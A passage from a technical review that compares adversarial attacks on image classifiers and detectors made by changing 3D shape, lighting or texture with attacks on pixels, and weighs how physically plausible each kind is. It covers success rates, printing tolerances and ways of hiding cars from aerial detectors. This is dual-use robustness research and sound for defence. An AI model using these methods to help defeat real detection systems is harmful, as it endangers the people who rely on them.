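Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a change of normals, light and material could reproduce a finished pixel attack. They took the altered picture Y + ΔY and searched for a change ΔX to the scene X that would minimise

‖Y + ΔY − r(X + ΔX)‖₁

where r is the renderer and the ℓ1 norm adds up the differences over all pixel values. They tried two optimisers with three step sizes each. On AlexNet, the distance hardly fell, and the false label survived in only 8 cases. In the vast majority of cases, the classifier went back to the correct label.

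They conclude that either no matching scene exists or current optimisers can't find it. An exact match is unlikely to exist, but the optimiser should have come closer, because it could change the normal at every pixel and so change that pixel's brightness. If a pixel attack alters red, green and blue independently, brightness changes alone can remove about a third of the squared difference in the part of the picture the object covers. Since the distance hardly fell, the search probably failed to find even this partial match.

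Getting the correct label back is also weak evidence, because the search began at the original scene, which AlexNet labelled correctly. A search that makes no progress therefore returns nearly the same picture and usually the same label. Zeng and colleagues suggest using the method as a defence, by finding a scene that approximates a suspicious picture and rendering that scene. This might remove a pixel attack, but it would tend to preserve an attack made by changing the scene.

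### A linear model of the gap

A simple model shows why having few parameters limits an attack. Suppose a picture has n pixel values and the classifier's loss has gradient g with respect to them. A small change δ to the picture changes the loss by g·δ. If δ can have length ε, the best pixel attack moves directly against g and lowers the loss by ε‖g‖.

An attacker with k physical parameters can only produce pixel changes of the form JΔ, where J holds the derivative of every pixel value with respect to every parameter. These changes form a subspace of at most k dimensions. The attacker lowers the loss most by moving against Pg, the part of g that lies in this subspace, which reduces the loss by ε‖Pg‖.

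If the subspace points in a random direction, it contains on average a fraction k/n of the squared length of g. At equal length, the gain relative to a pixel attack is therefore about

‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖ ≈ √(k/n)

For the 14 Blender parameters and a 448 by 448 pixel picture in three colours, n is 602,112 and the ratio is 0.5 per cent. The physical attack would have to change the picture about 207 times as much as the pixel attack to lower the loss by the same amount. This is only an illustration, since the picture size comes from the experiment with the other renderer.

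The same formula gives the following values for other sets of parameters:

| What the attacker controls | k | Gain relative to a pixel attack | Length needed relative to a pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Blender parameters | 14 | 0.5% | 207 times |
| Distant light on a matte object | 27 | 0.7% | 149 times |
| 5,000 visible vertices moving in or out | 5,000 | 9% | 11 times |
| The brightness of every pixel, through its normal | 200,704 | 58% | 1.7 times |

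Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a version of this rule in *Robustness of classifiers*. Their theorem shows that, for a linear classifier with two labels, an attack limited to 14 random directions needs a perturbation 135 to 420 times as long as the pixel attack's, with a probability of at least 90 per cent. They also tested the rule on real networks, including VGG-19. When they restricted attacks to random subspaces with 1 per cent of the dimensions, the average length needed was within 10 per cent of the prediction.

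For classifiers that aren't linear, the theorem requires the boundary between two labels to be nearly flat. With 14 directions, the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be about 900,000 times the length of the pixel attack. Fawzi and colleagues estimated from cross-sections that the boundaries of real networks may be flat enough for subspaces with a thousandth of the input's dimensions, or about 600 here, but whether they are flat enough for 14 is unknown.

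### Where the linear model fails

In Zeng and colleagues' tests on the classifiers, attacks on normals needed 1.8 to 1.9 times as much pixel change as pixel attacks did, which is close to the model's prediction. The ratio for question answering was 3.2, so the match on the classifiers may be partly luck.

The model's prediction for material is far off. Zeng and colleagues' renderer describes a material with 108 parameters, so under the model a material attack needs a change 75 times as large as a pixel attack does. The average pixel attack on AlexNet changed each channel by 0.84 levels, so a material attack would need a change of about 63 levels, well above the cap of 18. Yet 44 of the 233 material attacks on AlexNet succeeded.

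Physical parameters change an image's pixels in a structured way. Changing the material brightens or darkens whole regions of the object, which the classifier may rely on to recognise it. A random direction in pixel space looks like fine noise, which classifiers mostly ignore, so physical parameters may fool a classifier more easily than random directions do. In other cases they could do worse, for example if the network has learned from its training photographs to ignore the direction of the light.

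The linear model is also inaccurate for large changes. In one of Zeng and colleagues' Blender examples, rotating the object had little effect by itself, but adding the rotation to a change of colour reduced the network's confidence in the correct label by a further 26 percentage points. In a linear model, the effect of the rotation would be the same with or without the change of colour.

Inception-v3 mislabelled the great majority of Alcorn and colleagues' random poses, even though only six numbers define a pose. Turning a bus on its side changes most of its pixels, so a gradient measured with the bus upright is of little use for predicting the network's output after the turn. The experiment set no limit on pixel changes, and a limit of 18 levels would have ruled out almost all of those poses.

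Alcorn and colleagues found that each of their objects received at least 50 different wrong labels in random poses. This variety is relevant to attacks that seek a particular wrong label, where having few parameters might seem a greater handicap. They note that optimising pixels or textures can produce many different labels quite easily, but one might expect success with a fixed shape and texture to depend on how closely the object resembles the target class.

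### Displaced meshes

The linear model predicts much of the difference between Xiao and colleagues' near-total success with displaced meshes and Zeng and colleagues' results. By that model, an attack that displaces about 5,000 visible vertices would require a pixel change 11 times as large as a pixel attack does. That is roughly 8 levels per channel, if Xiao and colleagues' networks were as sensitive to pixel changes as ResNet-34 was in Zeng and colleagues' test. Xiao and colleagues set no cap on pixel changes, and they ran up to 5,000 iterations instead of Zeng and colleagues' 120.

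The meshes were probably also easier to attack, because Xiao and colleagues did not select for high confidence as Zeng and colleagues did.

Changing the colours of the same meshes gave almost identical success rates. Because both attacks succeeded nearly every time, the rates don't show which is harder. That comparison would require knowing how much each attack had to change the picture, but Xiao and colleagues measured shape changes by their unevenness and colour changes by their average size. Their results show that physical attacks can usually succeed, but not that shape is as easy to attack as pixels under the same limit.

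Xiao and colleagues also argue that altering a map of normals from a fixed camera, as Zeng and colleagues do, may restrict what the attacker can change and produce implausible shapes. Liu and colleagues argue that Zeng and colleagues' renderer, a neural network trained to imitate image formation, has inaccurate derivatives because its training is imperfect. These inaccuracies could have weakened the physical attacks, but not the pixel attacks, which don't use the renderer's derivatives.

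### How much depends on the search

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful optimiser might find more adversarial scenes. They kept the steps small so that few pixels would exceed the cap, and these small steps probably weakened the lighting attack as well as the material attack. On ResNet-34, the cap affected an average of only 1.6 pixels in a lighting attack.

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, compared several search methods on one task. They adapted three pixel attacks to change scene parameters, mainly the rotation of ShapeNet objects, and used them against VGG-16. The network's accuracy started at 98.6 per cent:

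| Search | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Method based on the Carlini-Wagner attack | 48.5% |
| Method based on repeated sign steps | 52.9% |
| Gradient descent | 65.7% |
| Random rotations of up to 43 degrees | 58.2% |

The result varied by 17 points depending on the gradient method, and random rotations lowered accuracy more than one of the three gradient methods did. Halton sampling, which spreads its trial settings evenly over the same wide range, lowered accuracy more than any of them. On ResNet-50, however, the gradient method that takes repeated sign steps lowered accuracy the most, so no single search was best for every network.

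Success rates also depend on the permitted range of rotation. When Jain and colleagues limited random rotations to 17 degrees, the network's accuracy on aeroplanes rose from 87.6 to 96.9 per cent, but its accuracy on buses rose only from 0 to 4 per cent.

Madan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an attacker can succeed with few parameters. Their evolution strategy changed only the ten numbers that describe the camera: its position, the point it looks at, its upward direction and its field of view. For 71 per cent of the images that ResNet18 labelled correctly, it found a nearby view that the model mislabelled, and the camera's position changed by 1.83 per cent on average. For a vision transformer, the rate was 85 per cent and the average change 1.34 per cent.

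These networks made many mistakes even on ordinary test images, and the search had no cap on pixel changes, so the rates are not comparable with those of Zeng and colleagues. The lighting attack had more parameters than the camera attack, with 11 for each of a scene's one to four lamps, but it succeeded less often on all seven networks tested. Its success rate was 42 per cent on ResNet18 and 65 per cent on the transformer. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine success by itself. Moving the camera shifts every outline in the image, which may explain why that attack succeeded more often.

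Madan and colleagues also compared search methods on artificial data, where each input was a list of random numbers in one of two ranges. They report that gradient search had previously found errors in this problem only with more than 60 dimensions. Their evolution strategy found errors near almost every correctly classified point with 20 dimensions, unless the training set was very large. Even with a large training set, the result depended on the network's random starting weights. Attacks on one network with 20 dimensions had a success rate of 14 per cent, but the average rate was 99 per cent for networks trained from new starting weights.

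### A comparison under one pixel limit

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, compared pixel attacks with attacks that adjust only a few parameters, under the same limit on pixel changes. The parameters controlled a generative model that changes facial features, such as nose shape, apparent age or glasses, rather than a 3D scene. The target was a network that classified faces as male or female with 99.7 per cent accuracy.

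They took the largest pixel change in their attacks on several features as the limit for the pixel attacks. These are the accuracies on 500 photographs after each attack:

| Attack | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pixels, one step (FGSM) | 91.6% |
| Pixels, repeated steps (PGD) | 26.2% |
| Pixels, Carlini-Wagner method | 0.0% |
| One facial feature | 14.0% |
| Three facial features | 1.0% |

The two attacks on facial features used a version of the Carlini-Wagner loss, so the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack is the fairest comparison. The pixel attack had a higher success rate, but by only 1 percentage point when the attacker could change three facial features. Success rates among the three pixel attacks differed by up to 92 points, so a badly chosen search method could easily have reversed the ranking.

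The limit, which Joshi and colleagues give as 1.74, was also very loose. If their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as is common for such generative models, that is 87 per cent of the range from black to white. A pixel attack with that limit can make a face unrecognisable. The experiment shows that adjusting a few numbers can be almost as effective as free control of the pixels when large changes are allowed, but it provides little evidence about limits as tight as 18 levels.

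Attacks were usually more effective when they changed more features. With this generative model, changing one feature reduced accuracy to between 14 and 52 per cent, and changing three together reduced it to between 1 and 3 per cent. But with a different generative model, accuracy was still 70.4 per cent after an optimiser changed five features. Taking the worst of ten random settings of the same five features reduced accuracy to 32.8 per cent, so the optimiser had failed to find much stronger attacks.

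Joshi and colleagues also ran a test on artificial 10-by-10-pixel images, where they could directly set the number of dimensions available to the attacker. Accuracy fell as that number rose, which matches the linear model's prediction. Adding a simple nonlinear step to the transformation weakened the attacks, which they found surprising and did not explain.

### Recent models

Studies of recent vision-language models have tested pixel and lighting attacks separately. The targeted pixel attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger pixel limits, but about 2 per cent of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every limit tested.

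*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) changed the light in a triangular part of the picture. The attack succeeded in up to 82 per cent of cases on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and lowered the accuracy of three other CLIP-type models by nearly 60 per cent. The paper compares these results with those of other lighting attacks, such as shadows and ITA.

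The pixel attack had to produce a chosen output, while the lighting attack only had to cause an error, and the two papers used different models and limits. These figures are therefore weak evidence that lighting is the stronger attack, the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues found. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of pixel attacks and 3D scene attacks on a recent vision-language model under the same limit. Such a study would need to use the same images and goal for both attacks, and report success at several pixel limits and numbers of steps, since Zeng and colleagues' results might have been quite different with a looser cap or a longer search.

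## Whether shape and lighting changes are more physically plausible than texture changes

Researchers who alter the shape or lighting of a scene often describe the result as more physically plausible than a computed pattern painted on an object. "Plausible" can mean that the change could happen without an attacker, that an attacker could produce it with real tools, or that a person looking at the scene wouldn't suspect anything.

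A change can pass one of these tests and fail another. Buses sometimes overturn without an attacker, but everyone on the street notices. A sticker on a bumper is cheap and doesn't look suspicious, but the exact pattern that fools a detector would hardly ever appear there by chance.

| Change | Could happen without an attacker | An attacker could produce it | An observer would not suspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
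| Pose or viewpoint | Yes | Yes, if the attacker can move the object or the camera | For a tilted mug, but not for an overturned bus |
| Light | Yes for sun and shadow, rarely for a computed mix of colours | On one surface, but not across a whole sky | For an ordinary shadow, but not for a projected pattern |
| Shape, tiny displacements | Dents occur, but not the computed pattern | Only on large objects | Probably, but untested |
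| Shape, large deformations | Rarely | Yes | Only if the object has no familiar shape |
| Reflectance | Yes, as surfaces get wet or worn | Probably, with varnish or polish | Probably, but untested |
| Painted texture | Dirt and stickers occur, but not the computed pattern | Yes | Depends on the object |

The evidence that adversarial changes occur without an attacker is strongest for pose, because Alcorn and colleagues found misclassified poses in ordinary photographs from the internet. They also cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a view that may have been unlike the system's training data.

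They argue that pixel attacks may not transfer well to the real world, because thousands of specially chosen, unrelated pixel values would almost never occur there. The same reasoning applies to an attack that moves 10,000 vertices separately. But only a few numbers describe the position of the sun or the tilt of a truck, so a harmful combination can easily arise by accident. How likely a change is to occur naturally therefore depends more on how many independent choices it requires than on whether it affects shape or colour.

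### The case for changing shape or light

Liu and colleagues start from the physical argument that an image rendered from an altered scene follows the renderer's model of light. An attacker who changes pixels directly also needs access to the camera or its output, which the owner can secure.

This argument favours scene changes over pixel changes, but it doesn't favour shape changes over texture changes. A renderer applies the same lighting model to a painted mesh as to a dented one. Liu and colleagues object that texture attacks change neighbouring dots independently. This makes the resulting pattern unlikely to occur naturally, but a printer can still produce it. Moving each vertex separately has the same weakness. *SAGA* (2022), an attack on neural networks that compress and rebuild meshes, found that doing so makes the surface bumpy, so it changed smooth patterns spread over the whole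 surface instead.

Xiao and colleagues argue that adding a pattern to a plain object may draw suspicion, whereas the object stays plain if only its shape changes. They also point out that painting an object doesn't alter its 3D shape, so a defence could rely on the shape.

Their own results weaken the point about suspicion. When they attacked the same plain meshes by changing their colour, the root-mean-square colour change averaged 0.011 for DenseNet and 0.013 for Inception-v3. If colours run from 0 to 1, that is about 3 levels out of 255. They describe both the shape and colour changes as barely noticeable. So a texture attack on a plain object doesn't have to be as conspicuous as a bright sticker, at least when the camera and the light are fixed.

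Shape has a clearer advantage against LiDAR scanners, which hardly register paint but which several groups have misled with 3D-printed objects.

### Tiny displacements as a kind of paint

Alcorn and colleagues object that the shape attack of Liu and colleagues is "effectively similar" to a texture attack because it keeps displacements infinitesimal to avoid changing which vertices are visible. The attack actually takes finite steps, and only the derivative assumes infinitesimal displacements. But the objection is largely correct for displacements that leave the outlines in place.

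On a matte surface, the brightness of a face is its albedo ρ multiplied by a factor F(n), which depends on the light and on the face's normal n. If the attack tilts the normal from n to n′, the attacker could get the same brightness by leaving the face where it was and repainting it with the albedo

ρ′ = ρ × F(n′) / F(n)

Tilting a matte face from 45 to 47 degrees away from a lamp has the same effect as making its paint 3.5 per cent darker. Because both versions are matte, the tilted and repainted faces match from every camera position. Repainting fails to reproduce a tilt only where the face receives no light at first, or where the paint would need an albedo above 1.

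It also means that a slightly reshaped object looks no less suspicious than its painted equivalent in a photograph taken under the original light, because the two look the same.

The two copies differ once the light moves, so an inspector with a torch could tell them apart. With the lamp at 45 degrees on the opposite side, the same tilt brightens the face by 3.4 per cent, while the paint still darkens it by 3.5 per cent. This difference is a drawback for an attacker who works outdoors, because the shading pattern, unlike the painted one, changes as the sun moves.

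The objection doesn't apply to larger deformations, which change an object's outline, the shadows it casts and the distances a laser measures. Matte paint can't reproduce any of these changes from all sides.

### Changing the light outdoors

Xiao and colleagues call lighting changes "less realistic in open environments" and consider shape and texture easier to change in practice. This is a fair criticism of the main lighting attack of Liu and colleagues, which adjusts the strength and colour of the light from every direction, because nobody can control light from the sky in that way.

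The criticism applies less to their skylight attack, because it changes only the sun's position and the haze. An attacker can't set these but can choose when to act, and the same conditions may occur with no attacker present. The sun moves about 15 degrees an hour, so a weakness that covers 5 degrees of its path would last about 20 minutes. However, the single published skylight example gives little evidence of how common such weaknesses are.

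An attacker also doesn't need to control all the light in a scene. Outdoor experiments have fooled sign classifiers by changing the light on a single sign, using cardboard to cast shadows or mirrors to reflect light. Those experiments used real cameras, whereas Xiao and colleagues tested their reshaped meshes only in rendered images. Their objection holds for light across a whole scene, but they give no experimental evidence that reshaping an object is easier than shading it.

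### Whether a 3D printer could make the displaced mesh

The smallest displacements are too small for common printers to reproduce accurately. Tilting a face by 2 degrees can require moving a vertex by only 0.035 per cent of the object's size, which is 0.035 millimetres on an object 10 centimetres across. Filament printers typically build in layers 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres thick, about three to nine times the displacement. Resin printers use layers of roughly 0.025 to 0.1 millimetres, which is about the size of the displacement. Plastic can also shrink or warp, which adds further error.

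Liu and colleagues set a limit of 0.002 in one comparison, which is a little more practical. If the mesh spans −1 to 1, this limit is 0.1 millimetres along each axis on a 10-centimetre object, or about the thickness of one thin layer of filament.

An attacker can make the displacement easier to print by tilting wider patches. The table shows the trade-off for a 10-centimetre square. The last column uses the linear model from the comparison with pixel attacks, in which attack strength for a fixed amount of image change grows with the square root of the number of independent choices.

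| Width of each patch | Height difference for a 2-degree tilt | Number of patches | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.035 mm | 10,000 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.21 mm | about 280 | 17% |
| 20 mm | 0.70 mm | 25 | 5% |

With 20-millimetre patches, a filament printer could produce the tilt in several layers, but the attack would have only a twentieth of its former strength. Restoring that strength would take tilts of about 40 degrees, far outside the range where the model is reliable. The real loss may be smaller, since classifiers may respond more strongly to broad changes than to fine ones. Still, attacks on the shading of small objects probably need larger and smoother deformations than the rendered examples suggest.

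Shape changes are easier to make on large objects. On a full-sized car, the same tilt needs a change of about 1.4 millimetres, which a body shop could plausibly produce with filler. Attacks on LiDAR and point clouds also depend less on fine detail, which is probably why printed objects, including those from ε-ISO, have succeeded there.

The mesh also has to describe a solid object. Hull and colleagues note that an attacker may need to process the mesh further before printing it, to make it watertight and remove degenerate faces. This can alter the surface again, so the attacker should also run the classifier on the repaired mesh.

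Painted and printed colours also have tolerances. A colour change of 3 levels out of 255 is about 1 per cent of the full range, and a printing error larger than that could erase it. Texture attacks on real objects therefore tend to use stronger patterns. Xiao and colleagues describe earlier work in which Athalye and colleagues made textures for a turtle and a baseball that fooled a classifier from various viewpoints. According to Zhu, Huang and colleagues, the turtle was 3D-printed and was classified as a rifle.

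*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* describes a test of printed texture patterns stuck to a 1:20 model car, which turned on a platform in front of a fixed camera. Hull and colleagues report that some attackers cover only a small area of a full-sized vehicle, such as a door, because covering all of it is expensive.

### What the simplified renderers leave out

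The renderer used by Liu and colleagues omits cast shadows, gloss and light that bounces between surfaces. Each of these can change a pixel by more than the 3.5 per cent that a 2-degree tilt produces.

Take a long right-angled groove with two equally wide, equally lit walls of albedo 0.8. Each wall sends about 29 per cent of its reflected light to the other. If B is the brightness of a wall and B₀ its brightness from the lamp alone, then on average

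B = B₀ + 0.8 × 0.29 × B

so B is about 1.3 times B₀. A renderer that stops after one bounce makes the groove 23 per cent too dark. A cast shadow has a larger effect still, because it removes all the direct light from the lamp.

Gloss makes a surface's appearance more sensitive to its shape. In the Phong model with an exponent of 100, tilting a face by 2 degrees dims the highlight by 22 per cent for a camera that was at the highlight's peak. A glossy plastic print could therefore show a much stronger shading pattern than the attacker computed for a matte one, and the pattern would change as the camera moved.

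An attack on a real object could still succeed, since classifiers still mislabelled about 60 per cent of the reshaped meshes in Mitsuba. But an image can follow a renderer's physics exactly and still differ substantially from what a camera would record.

### A photorealistic simulator with gradients

Better simulation could reduce this problem. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNDREAM, which connects the game engine Unreal Engine 5 with Mitsuba. Mitsuba provides the derivatives that Unreal lacks but can't easily simulate a busy street, so Unreal provides the realistic weather, lighting and movement.

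In each round, Unreal renders the scene and the victim model processes the images. UNDREAM then passes the loss gradient to a matching Mitsuba scene, which converts it into a texture change, and puts the new texture back on the object in Unreal. The attack can therefore account for how shadows and weather alter the pattern. Phute and colleagues contrast this with the usual method of pasting a finished pattern into images, where it looks wrong because the scene's light doesn't affect it.

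UNDREAM optimises only texture. The user chooses the shape, light, weather and camera path, which stay fixed during the attack. It makes texture attacks more realistic but does not test whether shape or lighting attacks would work better.

The reported attacks also restrict the paint very little. The PGD attack lowered classification accuracy from 100 to 33 per cent with a budget of 50, presumably in levels out of 255, and to 9.5 per cent with a budget of 255, which allows any colour. For detection, the lowest average precision is 6.9 per cent in the text but 14.3 per cent in the results table.

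Extending UNDREAM to shape would take more than a one-line code change. Its conversion copies the positions of the camera and the objects into Mitsuba, but Phute and colleagues don't mention copying the lamps. A misplaced lamp could reverse the gradient for shape, because the direction of the light determines whether tilting a mesh face brightens or darkens it. The mismatch matters less for paint, because a lighter colour makes a lit pixel brighter under any lamp.

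### Shape and texture on the same object

A few simulated experiments have compared the two directly. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues attacked three detectors that look for cars from above. They computed one texture or one deformation for all the cars with the differentiable renderer PyTorch3D, then tested it there and in Blender. The percentages give the share of detected cars that the change hid, less any cars that it newly revealed:

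| Change to the cars | PyTorch3D | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Any texture | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Coarse blocks, five fixed colours, windows left clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random coarse blocks in fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Shape only | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Shape and coarse blocks, optimised in turn | 89.3% | 77.9% |

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that changing shape alone works less well than unrestricted texture changes. That holds in PyTorch3D, but in Blender the shape attack did better by 9 percentage points. Blender is the more realistic renderer, so their results don't establish that texture is the stronger attack.

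However, the shape attack needed a very large deformation, moving parts of the surface by up to 0.4 times the car's width. On a car 1.8 metres wide, that is 72 centimetres, or about 6 pixels in the aerial photographs, which have a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues call such a deformation impractical because it would be expensive to build and would make the car hard to use. On their practicality scale, which combines cost, installation and operation, shape and unrestricted texture both score −3, while the coarse blocks with clear windows score +3.

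The main results include random textures but no random deformations, so some of the shape attack's success may come simply from giving a car an unfamiliar outline, much as a plain sphere on the roof confused LiDAR detectors. The aerial-image detectors were trained on synthetic images, and their average precision on real aerial photographs was only 49 to 64 per cent, so their weaknesses may differ from those of a detector in use.

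Combining shape and colour changes gave a better compromise. With coarse blocks of colour on the car, a deformation limit of 0.2 times its width was enough to hide nearly as many cars as shape changes alone did at 0.4, though that limit still allows deformations of 36 centimetres.

In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) report that texture changes succeeded more often than shape changes under the same per-pixel limit. They attacked simulated agents that move through a virtual house and answer questions about it. Changing the texture of objects by at most 32 levels per pixel lowered one agent's accuracy from 44.2 to 4.3 per cent on tasks that began 30 steps from the target.

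A shared pixel limit favours texture, which can change neighbouring pixels independently, whereas moving an outline can easily change a pixel by more than 32 levels. The result therefore doesn't show which change would be easier to make or hide in a real house. Unlike Liu, Tao and colleagues, Liu, Huang and colleagues thought texture more suitable than shape for future physical attacks, so they chose it for their main tests. They also found that the agents were mostly more sensitive to texture than to shape, in contrast to people. If that is right, a reshaped object is more likely than a repainted one to confuse a person before it fools the agent.

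Two comparisons on other objects also don't show which kind of change is more physically plausible. Xiao and colleagues succeeded almost every time with both shape and texture changes, and Li, Xiang and colleagues physically tested only the coloured version of their cylinder.

A brief search as of October 2026 found no study that built both a reshaped and a repainted version of the same object and tested them on the same victim model, so experiments have not settled which is more practical. A useful test would compare an unaltered copy of an object with copies that have an optimised shape, an optimised texture, a random change of shape and a random change of texture. Researchers would photograph all of them from the same positions under several lights, and ask people who hadn't seen the original whether anything looked wrong. Another copy, painted to match the shading of the reshaped one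 under a single lamp, would directly test the objection of Alcorn and colleagues.
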